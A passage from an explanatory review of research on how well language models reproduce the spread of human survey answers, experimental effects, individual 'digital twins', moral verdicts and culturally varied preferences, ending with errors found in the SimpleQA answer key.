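This gain is easy to overrate because a few stray answers can widen a distribution a lot. If the model that always answers 1 switched to 4 for a random 5% of people, its spread retention would rise from 0 to 0.74 and its Wasserstein distance would fall from 0.75 to 0.60, but its answers would still give no information about who holds which opinion.

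Asking GPT-4o for percentages and sampling from them had a stronger effect. Retention rose from 0.61 to 1.34, so the answers became too spread out, and the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.63 to 0.57. Accuracy fell by 12 points, much as the example predicts for a model that stops giving its top answer every time.

### Correcting a model with human answers

A researcher who only needs the population's answers can leave the model unchanged and correct its output. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, did this with 15 models and three surveys. They fitted a regression that uses the share a model gives an option to predict the share of people who choose it, then rescaled the predictions to add up to 100%. On questions not used in the fitting, alignment (the OpinionQA score) improved by 16.3% on average and in 94.8% of the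 combinations of survey, model and method. Describing the group to the model made no consistent difference.

The correction often needed only 1 to 10 human examples. Each example was a group's full set of percentages for one question, which may summarise hundreds of people's answers, so this doesn't mean that ten respondents are enough.

Most of the gain came from correcting for poor measurement methods. For the five main models, correction raised alignment from 64% to 85% when the distribution of answers was estimated from five repeated answers, but only from 80% to 85% when the models stated percentages. On the World Values Survey, nine of the fifteen combinations of model and method had identical scores of 80.3% after correction. The most likely explanation is that the regression had learned to ignore the model and give every option the same share. If so, part of the improvement came only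 from replacing extreme distributions with an even one.

The correction also affected groups differently but, unlike Ziaei's fine-tuning, it mostly helped the groups that the models had matched worst. When models output percentages, average alignment rose from 70% to 81% for Central Africa but fell from 86% to 83% for Australia and New Zealand.

In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, Jiang and Liu (2026) trained a small network on many sampled answers to each question instead of one, which let it use the model's uncertainty. This reduced the error in predicted population averages by up to 58%.

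A different kind of correction uses human answers to the very question being studied. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, estimate a population's average answer as

λ × (model's average for everyone) + average of (human answer − λ × model's answer) for the people surveyed,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to rely on the model. Suppose the model's average for a large population is 2.4. A hundred real people average 1.8, and the model's answers for those same people average 2.5. With λ = 1, the estimate is 2.4 + (1.8 − 2.5) = 1.7. With λ = 0, it is simply the human average, 1.8.

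They tested this on three American survey questions about daily food intake, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the error in the average was between 35% and 86%, depending on how they prompted or trained the model. With 100 human answers and λ chosen to minimise the estimated variance, the error was between 3% and 5%. The published range without correction, 24% to 86%, includes a baseline that used no model.

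The estimates relied mainly on the 100 people's answers, since the best λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3. Those answers are unbiased on their own if the sample is random. The model added as much precision as 1 to 14 extra respondents would have. With λ fixed at 1, the estimates were less precise than those based on the human answers alone.

Krsteski and colleagues also considered how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning the model and correcting it. The error was lowest when 200 went to fine-tuning. A correction to the overall average can still harm a particular group. In the food survey, the correction reduced the error for six of the seven reported groups but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Such a correction also leaves the simulated people's individual answers as biased as before.

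### Training on whole distributions, and its side effects

Some researchers train a model directly on the survey percentages. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, October 2026) does this with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small assistant model. For each OpinionQA question, the loss is −Σ P log Q, where P is the share of people who choose an option and Q is the probability the model gives it. Unlike Ziaei's DPO, this loss doesn't favour a single answer.

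Training reduced the average Wasserstein distance on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13, while choosing the best single temperature for the original model reduced it only to 0.17. Training on one topic almost always improved answers on others, especially related ones. For example, training on questions about politics or COVID-19 improved the model's answers about trust in institutions. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites similar work in which models trained on some countries' percentages did better on new countries.

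However, the training also made Jo's model less accurate and less certain in most of the MMLU exam subjects reported. Jo suggests that learning to spread its probability over the letters A to D made the model worse at exams in which only one of those letters is correct. The model's replies to ordinary requests did not noticeably change.

The side effects were different when Jo trained the same model on *Family Feud*, a game show based on surveys in which people give short answers in their own words. Asked to name something people read besides books, for example, 49 of 100 people said magazines. The model's answers moved somewhat closer to people's, and its MMLU scores rose. But it cut off about one story in three, and its jokes had no punchlines; one was only the question "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" Jo describes this as a loss of creative ability, but the model may just have learned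 to stop early.

Improving a model's match with some groups can also leave others the worst matched. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) fine-tuned the Polish model Bielik on the answers that its five worst-matched groups, all American, most often gave to 236 questions. On a separate question about the importance of God, the distance between the model's answers and those groups' answers fell by 16.8%. After fine-tuning, the five worst-matched groups all consisted of elderly Chinese people.

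## Predicting new experiments and particular people

Surveys record what people already think, while an experiment shows different material to randomly chosen groups and compares their responses. Predicting the result means estimating how the change in material affects those responses. Researchers hope to use such predictions to screen ideas before they pay for participants. Companies also sell "digital twins", models that answer as one particular person would.

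### New experiments

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 studies, drawn from a public archive of American experiments. In one study, participants read about Emily, whose parents are factory workers and whose university will cover the costs her parents can't pay. Participants then rated from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to recommend that she study history.

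Each training example gives one participant's demographic details, the material that person saw and the question, and the model learns to produce that person's answer. Kolluri and colleagues used 170 whole studies for training and the other 40 for testing, so fine-tuning included nothing from the test studies, though pretraining might have included some of that material because the studies were public.

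They converted every scale to run from 0 to 1, then measured the Wasserstein distance between predicted and human answers to each question in each condition (version of the material). Their accuracy score for individuals is 1 minus the average gap between the predicted and real answers, as a share of the scale. The model in the last row is called Socrates.

| Model | Distance from human answers | Individual accuracy |
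|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, assistant version | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Qwen with DPO | 0.181 | 74.0% |
| Qwen with supervised fine-tuning | 0.151 | 69.5% |

Before supervised fine-tuning, the predictions matched the human distributions no better than a uniform guess. Fine-tuning brought them 26% closer, but individual accuracy fell, the same trade-off between accuracy and spread as in opinion surveys. Spread retention was 0.80 for GPT-4o and 1.02 for a smaller Socrates model built on Llama.

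Even a perfect model would not match a finite sample exactly. Kolluri and colleagues estimated this unavoidable distance at 0.125 by randomly resampling the original responses. By that estimate, Socrates closed two thirds of the gap between a uniform guess and the best possible score. But the estimate looks too high. SocSci210 averages nearly 500 responses for each combination of condition and question, and resampling groups of that size should produce a distance below 0.02. Unless the test groups were much smaller, Socrates has more room to improve than the published limit suggests.

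Predictions were much better when the training data included part of the same experiment. Fine-tuning reduced the Llama model's distance by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063, when the data included other conditions of the experiment, and by 49% when it included other questions. The method is therefore most useful to a researcher who has already run an experiment and wants to try a new version of it.

### Averages and treatment effects

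None of these scores measures whether a model predicts treatment effects, the differences between conditions that experiments are designed to find. Suppose people's answers on a seven-point scale average 4.0 in one group and 4.3 in the other. A model whose answers have the right shape but average 4.15 in both groups is only 0.025 away from each, a far better score than Socrates's, but it predicts no effect. Kolluri and colleagues report no score for the effects themselves, though they argue, correctly, that every statistical test depends on the distributions. They cite earlier work in which prompted models exaggerated effects by 2 to 10 times and got the direction of significant effects wrong 10–32% of the time.

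Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) did score effects in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. They fine-tuned Chiron, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, partly on 63 experiments and tested it on 15 others. They expressed effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. A model whose answers vary too little will therefore exaggerate d even if its averages are right. For example, if the averages differ by 0.3 points, d is 0.2 when the standard deviation is 1.5 and 0.6 when it is 0.5.

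Most published experiments report averages and spreads but not each participant's answers. To get training examples, Ye and colleagues took answers from a panel of language models and edited as few as possible to make each group's size, average, spread and treatment effects match the published figures. They then trained Chiron on these examples to produce the whole range of answers in each condition. The participants in its training data are therefore fictional, and only their overall statistics come from people.

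On the 15 test studies, Chiron's average error in d was 0.224, which is larger than a small effect (0.2). The original Qwen model's error was 0.798, and the errors of the frontier models GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranged from 1.254 to 3.895. Chiron predicted the right direction for 90.5% of effects. The other models did so for 78.6–83.3% but badly overestimated the size of the differences. The errors in d come from only 25 effects in eight studies, and d can become enormous when scores barely vary, so a few cases may account for much of the frontier models' error.

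Chiron was no better than the other models at predicting which differences would be statistically significant. It correctly predicted 20 of the significant effects and 14 null results, so it was right on 34 of 53 tests. The other models predicted significance almost everywhere, so they found 29 to 31 of the significant effects but recognised only 2 to 5 null results, and were right on 32 to 36 tests. Researchers could use Chiron to estimate effect sizes more realistically, but they can't yet rely on it to choose which experiments to run.

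### Decision models

Another approach uses a different kind of model. A decision model reads a situation and a fixed list of options, then gives a probability for each option in a single step, without writing out any reasoning. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, compared ten of these with eight language models in three settings:

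- a survey asking American households how they would respond to an unexpected rise or fall in earnings;
- five classic economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger;
- a hiring experiment in which applicants to a call centre chose between a standard office job and one with different working arrangements, at varying wages.

In all three, the four decision models with the best scores on general benchmarks came closer to the human distributions than the language models did. In the spending survey, most of the language models did worse than a uniform guess. In the hiring experiment, the share of people choosing each job changed gradually as the difference in pay grew. The four decision models followed this curve, but the language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other.

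Language models did better at giving typical answers in the games. Saxena and colleagues measured this by the chance that a random answer from the model is more common among people than a random person's answer. Less varied answers can score higher on this measure. If 50, 30, 15 and 5% of people choose the four options, a model that always gives the most common answer has a 50% chance of giving a more common answer than a random person, while one random person has a 32% chance against another. Several language models scored higher than people for this reason.

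The advantage in spread may come partly from how the models answered. The decision models gave probabilities, while the language models gave one answer at a time. Meister and colleagues had found that language models match human distributions much better when they state percentages, but the main comparison did not use that method.

The decision models also didn't reproduce the variation in human choices that comes from inattention. About 25–30% of the job applicants weren't paying attention and chose at random, but the estimated rate was below 10% for nearly all the models. Saxena and colleagues removed the estimated inattention before comparing the curves, so their result applies only to attentive people.

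All the human data in this comparison were public before the models were trained. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* article by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues as evidence that models can predict effects they have not read about. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that language models' predictions can remain accurate for experiments published after the models' training data ends. Testing models on such experiments is closer to predicting a new experiment than testing them on old studies withheld from fine-tuning.

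### Interviews and digital twins

A model can predict a group well without any information about its individual members. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used transcripts of two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people to build agents, each a language model that answered questions as one of those people. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, the agents matched people's answers 85% as well as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later.

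Peng, Gui and colleagues tested a similar idea on new questions in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), since published in *Science Advances*. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, finances and other traits. Of these, 1,784 returned for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's record, about 128,000 characters long, and had it answer the same new questions.

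Accuracy is calculated as it was for Socrates, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers track differences between people on the same question.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
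| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record made no significant difference to accuracy compared with demographic facts alone, but it did improve the correlation. For example, suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. If twins based on demographics both answer 3, and twins based on the full records answer 3 and 5, every answer is off by one point, but only the twins based on the full records put the two people in the right order.

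A correlation of 0.197 is weak, about the same as that between height and intelligence. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) distinguishes twins' ability to reproduce an average treatment effect from their ability to predict individual respondents. The second ability limits how much human data they can replace. With the kind of correction that Krsteski and colleagues used, a correlation of r can reduce the variance of an estimated average by at most r². Here the limit is about 4%, so twins could replace only about 40 people in a survey of 1,000.

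Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original dataset. None did better overall than GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.232. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT.

The records may be part of the problem, because five hundred answers apparently help only a little in predicting how someone will respond to something unrelated. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same records and some participants' answers to each new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on 650 people's answers. The twins, which were given no answers to the new questions, matched the correlation of a conventional model trained on about 180 people, so they were using much of the available information about differences between people.

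### Why 85% and 0.75 are not comparable

The interview agents' 85% is a ratio, while the twins' 0.75 is a raw score. An earlier test of twins from Twin-2K-500 reported a raw accuracy of 72% and a ratio of 88%, which is the raw accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers. These figures imply that people repeated their own answers with about 82% accuracy.

There is a good reason to take repeatability into account, since no model can reliably predict answers that people themselves change. But division also raises the score of a model that knows nothing. The next table shows what would happen to the newer results if repeatability were again 82%, which is an assumption. The last column gives

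(a − b) / (r − b),

where a is the raw accuracy, b is the 0.629 from random answers and r is the repeatability. It measures how far a method gets from random answers to the level at which people repeat themselves.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy divided by repeatability | Progress beyond random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 91% | 62% |
| 14 demographic facts | 91% | 61% |
| Nothing about the person | 90% | 55% |
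| Random answers, no model | 77% | 0% |

After division, random answers score 77% and a model with no personal information scores 90%. The raw baseline is high because a guess on a rating scale is rarely at the opposite end from the right answer. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, always choosing the midpoint would give a raw score of 75%.

An 85% relative score therefore doesn't show how much the interviews contributed unless it comes with the score of a model that wasn't given them. The two studies also used different questions. Peng and colleagues add that the interview study's data aren't public and that outsiders can't tell how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The interview study reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting which statements nearly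 everyone agrees with, even if it can't distinguish one person from another.

Interviews can make predictions much more accurate in some tests. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) describes a study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, who interviewed 54 people and asked models to predict their answers about new situations involving public healthcare, surveillance and housing. Reading the interview raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 39.8% to 63.1%. The best model reached 68.6%, while people's own consistency over two weeks was 85.7%. Dividing the best model's accuracy by people's consistency gives 80%.

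Longer interviews did not reliably help with new situations. One Qwen model's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as it read more rounds of conversation. An interview can reveal what someone values without revealing how much it would take to change their mind. In the healthcare questions, GPT-4o was right only 49.4% of the time about whether a person's view would change, though when it predicted a change, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time.

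### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues described five patterns in the twins' errors. The first is a lack of individuality. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those GPT-4.1 gave with no personal information (an average gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (0.252).

The second is stereotyping. The gap between twins with the full record and twins with only demographic facts was just 0.132. This is weak evidence by itself, because the same model produced both sets of answers and the full record includes the same demographic facts. The evidence is clearer in a study of fees and surcharges, where liberals supported price regulation more than conservatives did, but the twins exaggerated liberals' support.

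The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, and moderate religious attendance. Using them in place of a survey would therefore misrepresent some groups more than others, even if the overall score looked acceptable.

The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins' answers expressed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more comfort with hiring by algorithm than those of the people they represented. The twins also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. A company that used twins to test public reactions to an AI hiring tool would get results that were too favourable.

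### Too rational to be human

The fifth distortion is excess rationality. In the study of fees, the twins knew far more about the charges than their human counterparts did, and they did better on questions that required numeracy. In a test of the attraction effect, people were more likely to choose an option when a similar but inferior one appeared beside it, but the twins did not show this effect.

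Most of this would be an improvement in an assistant. But if 40% of people know about a surcharge, a twin that always answers as if the person knows will be wrong about the other 60%. Telling a model to make more mistakes wouldn't solve this, because its mistakes would also have to match each person's. More capable models may be worse here. Saxena and colleagues note that frontier models often become "hyper-rational" on economic tests, which fits the losses that Binz and colleagues found after post-training.

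The twins did show some human biases, especially famous ones. People often stay with the default option. In an experiment on green energy plans, only the people showed this effect. In a well-known experiment on organ donation, the twins showed it strongly and the people did not show it at all. In another study, a reminder to think about accuracy before sharing news made the twins favour true headlines over false ones, as earlier research would predict, but had no reliable effect on the people.

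In these cases the twins appear to have predicted the results in the published literature rather than the participants' own responses. This could inflate the scores of any model tested on published experiments, including Socrates, Chiron and the decision models. The safest test therefore uses human responses collected after the model's training ended.

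## Whose judgements count: moral verdicts and preferences from many countries

Researchers can check a digital twin against one person's answers, but they have no such check for a chatbot that gives moral advice, because people disagree about the right answer and the majority may be wrong. Several groups have trained models on people's moral verdicts and preferences anyway, and each had to decide whose judgements to use.

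### Training on verdicts from Reddit

Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, trained three small open models on verdicts about morally ambiguous situations. The verdicts came from *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020), a dataset in two parts. The Anecdotes are about 32,000 stories from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The Dilemmas are 10,000 pairs of actions taken from those stories, such as telling a family to keep their toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk chose the less ethical action in each pair. (All five who saw this one chose the library.)

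The main score was cross-entropy, which is log loss averaged over people's votes, so lower is better. In one pair, 80% of workers thought it was worse to be angry with a boyfriend for his distrust than to post amateur work on a piano forum. The best possible score for that pair is 0.50. Before fine-tuning, Mistral assigned a 95% probability to the piano post being worse, which gave it a score of about 2.4.

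| Model | Dilemmas: before, after | Anecdotes: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732, 0.699 | 0.697, 0.650 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709, 0.700 | 0.670, 0.665 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.743, 0.684 | 0.853, 0.601 |

Every score improved, but most of the gains were small. On the Dilemmas, only Llama ended up better than 0.693, the score for giving each option 50%. BERT and RoBERTa, older models that are less than a tenth of the size and classify text instead of writing it, had scored 0.606 and 0.577 when Lourie and colleagues trained them on the same data. The best possible score was about 0.498. Part of the older models' lead may come from a final adjustment to their confidence, which Senthilkumar and colleagues don't report making. The Anecdotes scores aren't comparable, because Lourie and colleagues kept five possible verdicts, which Senthilkumar and colleagues reduced to two.

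A second score, the Dirichlet-multinomial loss, fell by 24–32% in five of the six comparisons. Lourie and colleagues had used it because a probability of 50% can mean either that an even split is likely or that any split is possible. A model with a Dirichlet output gives each option a positive number instead of a probability. If the numbers are 50 and 50, the model predicts a nearly even split, and five unanimous votes for the first option have a probability of 3%. If they are 1 and 1, every split is equally likely, and the same five votes have a probability of 17%.

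The target in this work was how a self-selected group voted. For the Anecdotes, that group was whoever chose to reply on one forum. The median story had only eight votes, so a split of 6–2 or wider would occur 29% of the time even if the forum's readers were evenly divided. For the Dilemmas, the researchers vetted workers with a program that rates people partly by how well they agree with others. This removes careless workers but may also remove some with unusual views.

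Models match this forum's verdicts worst on the dilemmas that divide its members. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 1,618 newer dilemmas from the forum. For the best single models, the share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from people's by 0.25 on average, and by 0.34 where people were most divided. A model that always gave the majority verdict would show the same pattern, since its error would equal the minority's share of verdicts.

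The models also drew on a narrower range of values than people did. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of the values in their explanations, compared with 35% for people's ten most common. Telling the models to reason from sets of values that people had used on similar topics improved their match with people by 64%.

### What an average hides

Dataset builders often combine several people's votes into one label. Suppose 1,000 people judge whether a remark about some group is insulting. 100 of them belong to the group, and 90 of those members find it insulting, as do 90 of the other 900 people.

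Overall, 18% find it insulting. The majority label is therefore "not insulting", which contradicts 90% of the people the remark is about. If a company asked five of the 1,000 people at random, a majority of the five would call it insulting only 4% of the time. Recording the 18% is better, but a reader could mistake it for mild disagreement across the whole population. A model that reproduced that figure would have a total variation distance of 0 from the whole population, 0.08 from the larger group and 0.72 from the smaller one.

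Errors about different groups can also cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equally large groups, one of which chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still gets the overall share of 50% right, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

Training on vote shares instead of majority labels helps a little. When Lourie and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, its cross-entropy on the Dilemmas fell from 0.578 to 0.570. But vote shares alone can't show whether a particular group disagreed with the majority. To show that, a dataset has to record who cast each vote and include enough people from each group to give a reliable estimate.

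### Four kinds of human target

"Human judgement" can mean what people do, what they say, what they would say after reflection, or what informed experts say. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Ana is 30 and drinks heavily, while Ben is 55 and hardly drinks. The answers in this table are invented.

| Target | Where the record comes from | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | Past decisions by the hospital's volunteer panel | Ben, because the panel has usually passed over heavy drinkers |
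| What people say | A public survey | Ana, because she is younger |
| What people would say after reflection | The same public after two days of hearing arguments | Toss a coin, because both lives count equally |
| What informed experts say | Transplant specialists | Whoever is the better tissue match |

A developer could train a model on any of these records and truthfully describe it as aligned with human judgement.

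Experiments on moral judgement mostly record what people say. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared models with people on fourteen choices between patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. People tended to favour younger patients and lighter drinkers, and most models agreed. When only the number of dependents differed, some models preferred the patient with fewer, unlike most people. People gave the less popular answer 17% of the time, compared with 0.2–6% for the models. The models also rarely chose to toss a coin when they could. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions made them express indecision more often, though still not in the way people do. The researchers note that real allocation also depends on medical and legal constraints, so these choices are not a guide to what a hospital should do.

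People's moral verdicts can change quickly. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, showed some of them how the forum had voted, and then asked again. Seeing the votes raised the share of verdicts that people reversed or held less confidently from 5.3% to 15.9%. It also made other participants more confident. Participants saw numbers but no arguments, so some of the change may be conformity rather than reflection. Even so, a dataset of first verdicts evidently misses some of what people would say a few minutes later.

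Whether larger models seem closer to people can depend on which human judgements they are compared with. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with human answers in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance from the human answers by about a fifth. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of Americans who had judged 116 short descriptions of moral violations. Each company's larger models were further from the Americans' judgements than its smaller ones.

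### Three ways to serve disagreement

Once a developer has chosen a group of people, the model still needs a way to handle their disagreements. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this.

A model with Overton pluralism presents every reasonable view in its reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Asked about the kidney, the model would give the arguments for choosing Ana, choosing Ben, tossing a coin and using medical criteria. With steerable pluralism, the user chooses a viewpoint and the model answers from it, for example by applying the principle of saving the most years of life. Distributional pluralism is another name for distributional alignment. If 60% of the public would choose Ana and 40% Ben, the model names Ana in 60% of conversations.

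Matching a population suits a simulator but not an adviser, as in the knuckle example. An adviser that matched the population would often give two doctors opposite answers about the kidney, and neither doctor would learn that people disagree. An adviser should usually present the reasonable views, and answer from a single viewpoint when the user asks for one.

Presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They intend this for questions without an established answer. On the question about cracking knuckles, the second test would count a popular myth as reasonable, so a developer has to decide which questions are open before applying the test. A model also creates a false balance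 if it gives a fringe view the same space as a well-supported one. Stating how much support each view has would help, but models did this badly when Sorensen and colleagues were writing.

The other two forms also have drawbacks. A model that answers as a member of some group may produce a stereotype, and a developer may not want to offer some viewpoints, such as a hate group's. A model that matches a population also reproduces its prejudices, as Santurkar and colleagues warned.

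To present several views, a model must detect that a question is contested. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025) tested this with ten small models and 2,998 questions from opinion polls. The models' uncertainty rose with disagreement among respondents, and the best measures of uncertainty had correlations above 0.5 in every model. But the models' rankings of the answers had almost no relation to the answers' popularity.

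Researchers have done the least work on Overton pluralism, the form that best suits an adviser. Wu and Bodhwani found 18 cases of work on distributional pluralism with a clearly defined human group, 16 on steerable pluralism and only four on Overton pluralism in the research they reviewed. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for training a single small model to give several views. An earlier system needed a set of models for different communities and another model to summarise their answers.

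### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two large datasets record the preferences of a wider range of people than most developers have consulted. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked people to talk with language models about subjects of their choice, including values and controversies, and to rate the replies. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, built the second dataset, Community Alignment, which they describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

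| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Source of replies | 21 models | One model |
| Judgement | Rate each reply from 1 to 100 | Choose the best of four |

Participants in PRISM first said how important qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity were to them. Their answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring particular replies, so training a model on people's stated principles would give it a different target from training it on their ratings.

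The ranking of models also depended on who was rating. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model rose seven places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants from Africa, and a Llama model of the same size fell seven places when they counted only those from Asia. Some of this variation is noise, because even random samples of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings. But no model pleased everyone, and in the American sample even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of giving a participant's favourite of the four replies on screen.

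In another test, small groups of Americans chose one model for the whole population. All-male groups of 100 tended to choose a model that women and non-binary people liked less. All-white groups of 100 made average satisfaction across the population slightly higher than representative groups did, but left non-white people worse off.

PRISM also has limits. Every participant spoke English, and more than 40% came from Britain or the United States. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that people can only choose among the replies they see. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and every reply offers secular comfort, a religious user can't express a preference for a prayer.

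To measure this, they surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, separately from the dataset. Participants chose among replies written to be traditional or secular, or to emphasise either security or self-expression. People within each country differed widely, but 21 models almost always gave secular replies that emphasised self-expression when they answered in English. The range of values in those replies covered only 41% of people's preferences. Sampling four replies from a model usually didn't help, because in 60–80% of cases the four included no traditional reply or none that emphasised security.

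To get more varied replies, they asked one model to write four at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. They then used questions from PRISM to train models to favour each kind of value. Models trained on the original PRISM replies expressed the intended value hardly more than before, while those trained on the more varied replies beat the original models in about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both picked the preferred replies and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied replies make a value easier for a model to learn, but it doesn't show that people liked the trained models better.

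In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on Community Alignment data from one country at a time. They then compared the model's answers to 900 practical dilemmas against GLOBE, an older study of managers' values in 62 societies. Training on Indian preferences brought the model moderately closer to India's GLOBE profile, but training on Brazilian preferences didn't bring it closer to Brazil's.

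Their own dataset, PLURAL, did better. Language models generated its examples from individual answers to international values surveys, and training on those examples reduced the error by 15.7–27.7% in five countries. When Indians compared the two models' replies, they had a 62% chance of choosing the PLURAL model's as more typical of their country. In Brazil the figure was 52%, about the same as random choice. These tests favour PLURAL because they measure national values, whereas Community Alignment records which replies people like for any reason.

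Training on PLURAL made the countries' models too similar, as in the survey studies. Models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) kept about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles, and those trained with supervised fine-tuning kept about 30%.

### Whether behaviour can set norms

Wider samples make a model more representative, but it may still give bad advice. If employers in some country interview fewer applicants with foreign names, a model trained on their decisions will do the same, and the better it matches them, the more it will discriminate. People also make mistakes and act against their own principles, so a record of how often they do something doesn't establish that it is right.

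The same objection applies to what people say. Agarwal and colleagues kept only survey questions about what people ought to do and left out those about personal habits and perceptions of the world. Some respondents still said that bribery was justifiable or that men should have more right to a job than women, and PLURAL contains examples defending those positions. Kirk and colleagues add that people's preferences may conflict with their interests, as when users want a model to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them.

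The usual reply is that every alternative also rests on someone's judgement. If experts set the norms, someone has to choose the experts, and if the norms come from a set of principles, someone has to write the principles. The conclusions of a public assembly depend on who attends and what the organisers tell them. Even excluding harmful views from a dataset requires someone to decide which views are harmful.

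This reply is correct, but showing that no source of norms is neutral doesn't give behaviour any authority. The alternatives also have the advantage that people can ask experts or the writers of a rule for their reasons and challenge them, whereas a percentage contains no reasons. Records of human judgement are still useful evidence about which questions divide people and who would object to an answer. Lourie and colleagues similarly distinguish deciding which norms to build into a system, which people must do, from predicting a community's norms, which a model can learn to do from data.

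Asking the public whether models should follow its values also doesn't settle the question, because people disagree. PRISM participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average, with little disagreement. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, with answers spread widely above and below that.

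## Which facts count: faulty answer keys, changing knowledge and official definitions

PRISM participants mostly agreed that a model should be accurate. But to reward accuracy, a developer has to compare the model's answers with some record of the facts. That record may contain mistakes or go out of date, and on political subjects people disagree about who should write it.

### Errors in the answer key

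Each short question in SimpleQA has at least two web pages as sources and, according to *HalluLens* (2025), should have a single answer that doesn't change over time. Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google still found many faults in the set (*SimpleQA Verified*, 2025). They first removed near-duplicates (119 questions were about when a Colombian municipality was founded), questions whose sources restrict AI companies' use of their pages, and questions of over-represented types. That left 1,218 of the 4,326 questions.

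They then compared the answer key with the original sources and with the answers of several models that could search the web. They dropped 101 questions that were ambiguous or had more than one answer in the sources, and 44 numerical questions where the key and the sources differed by more than 5%. These 145 questions were 11.9% of the 1,218.

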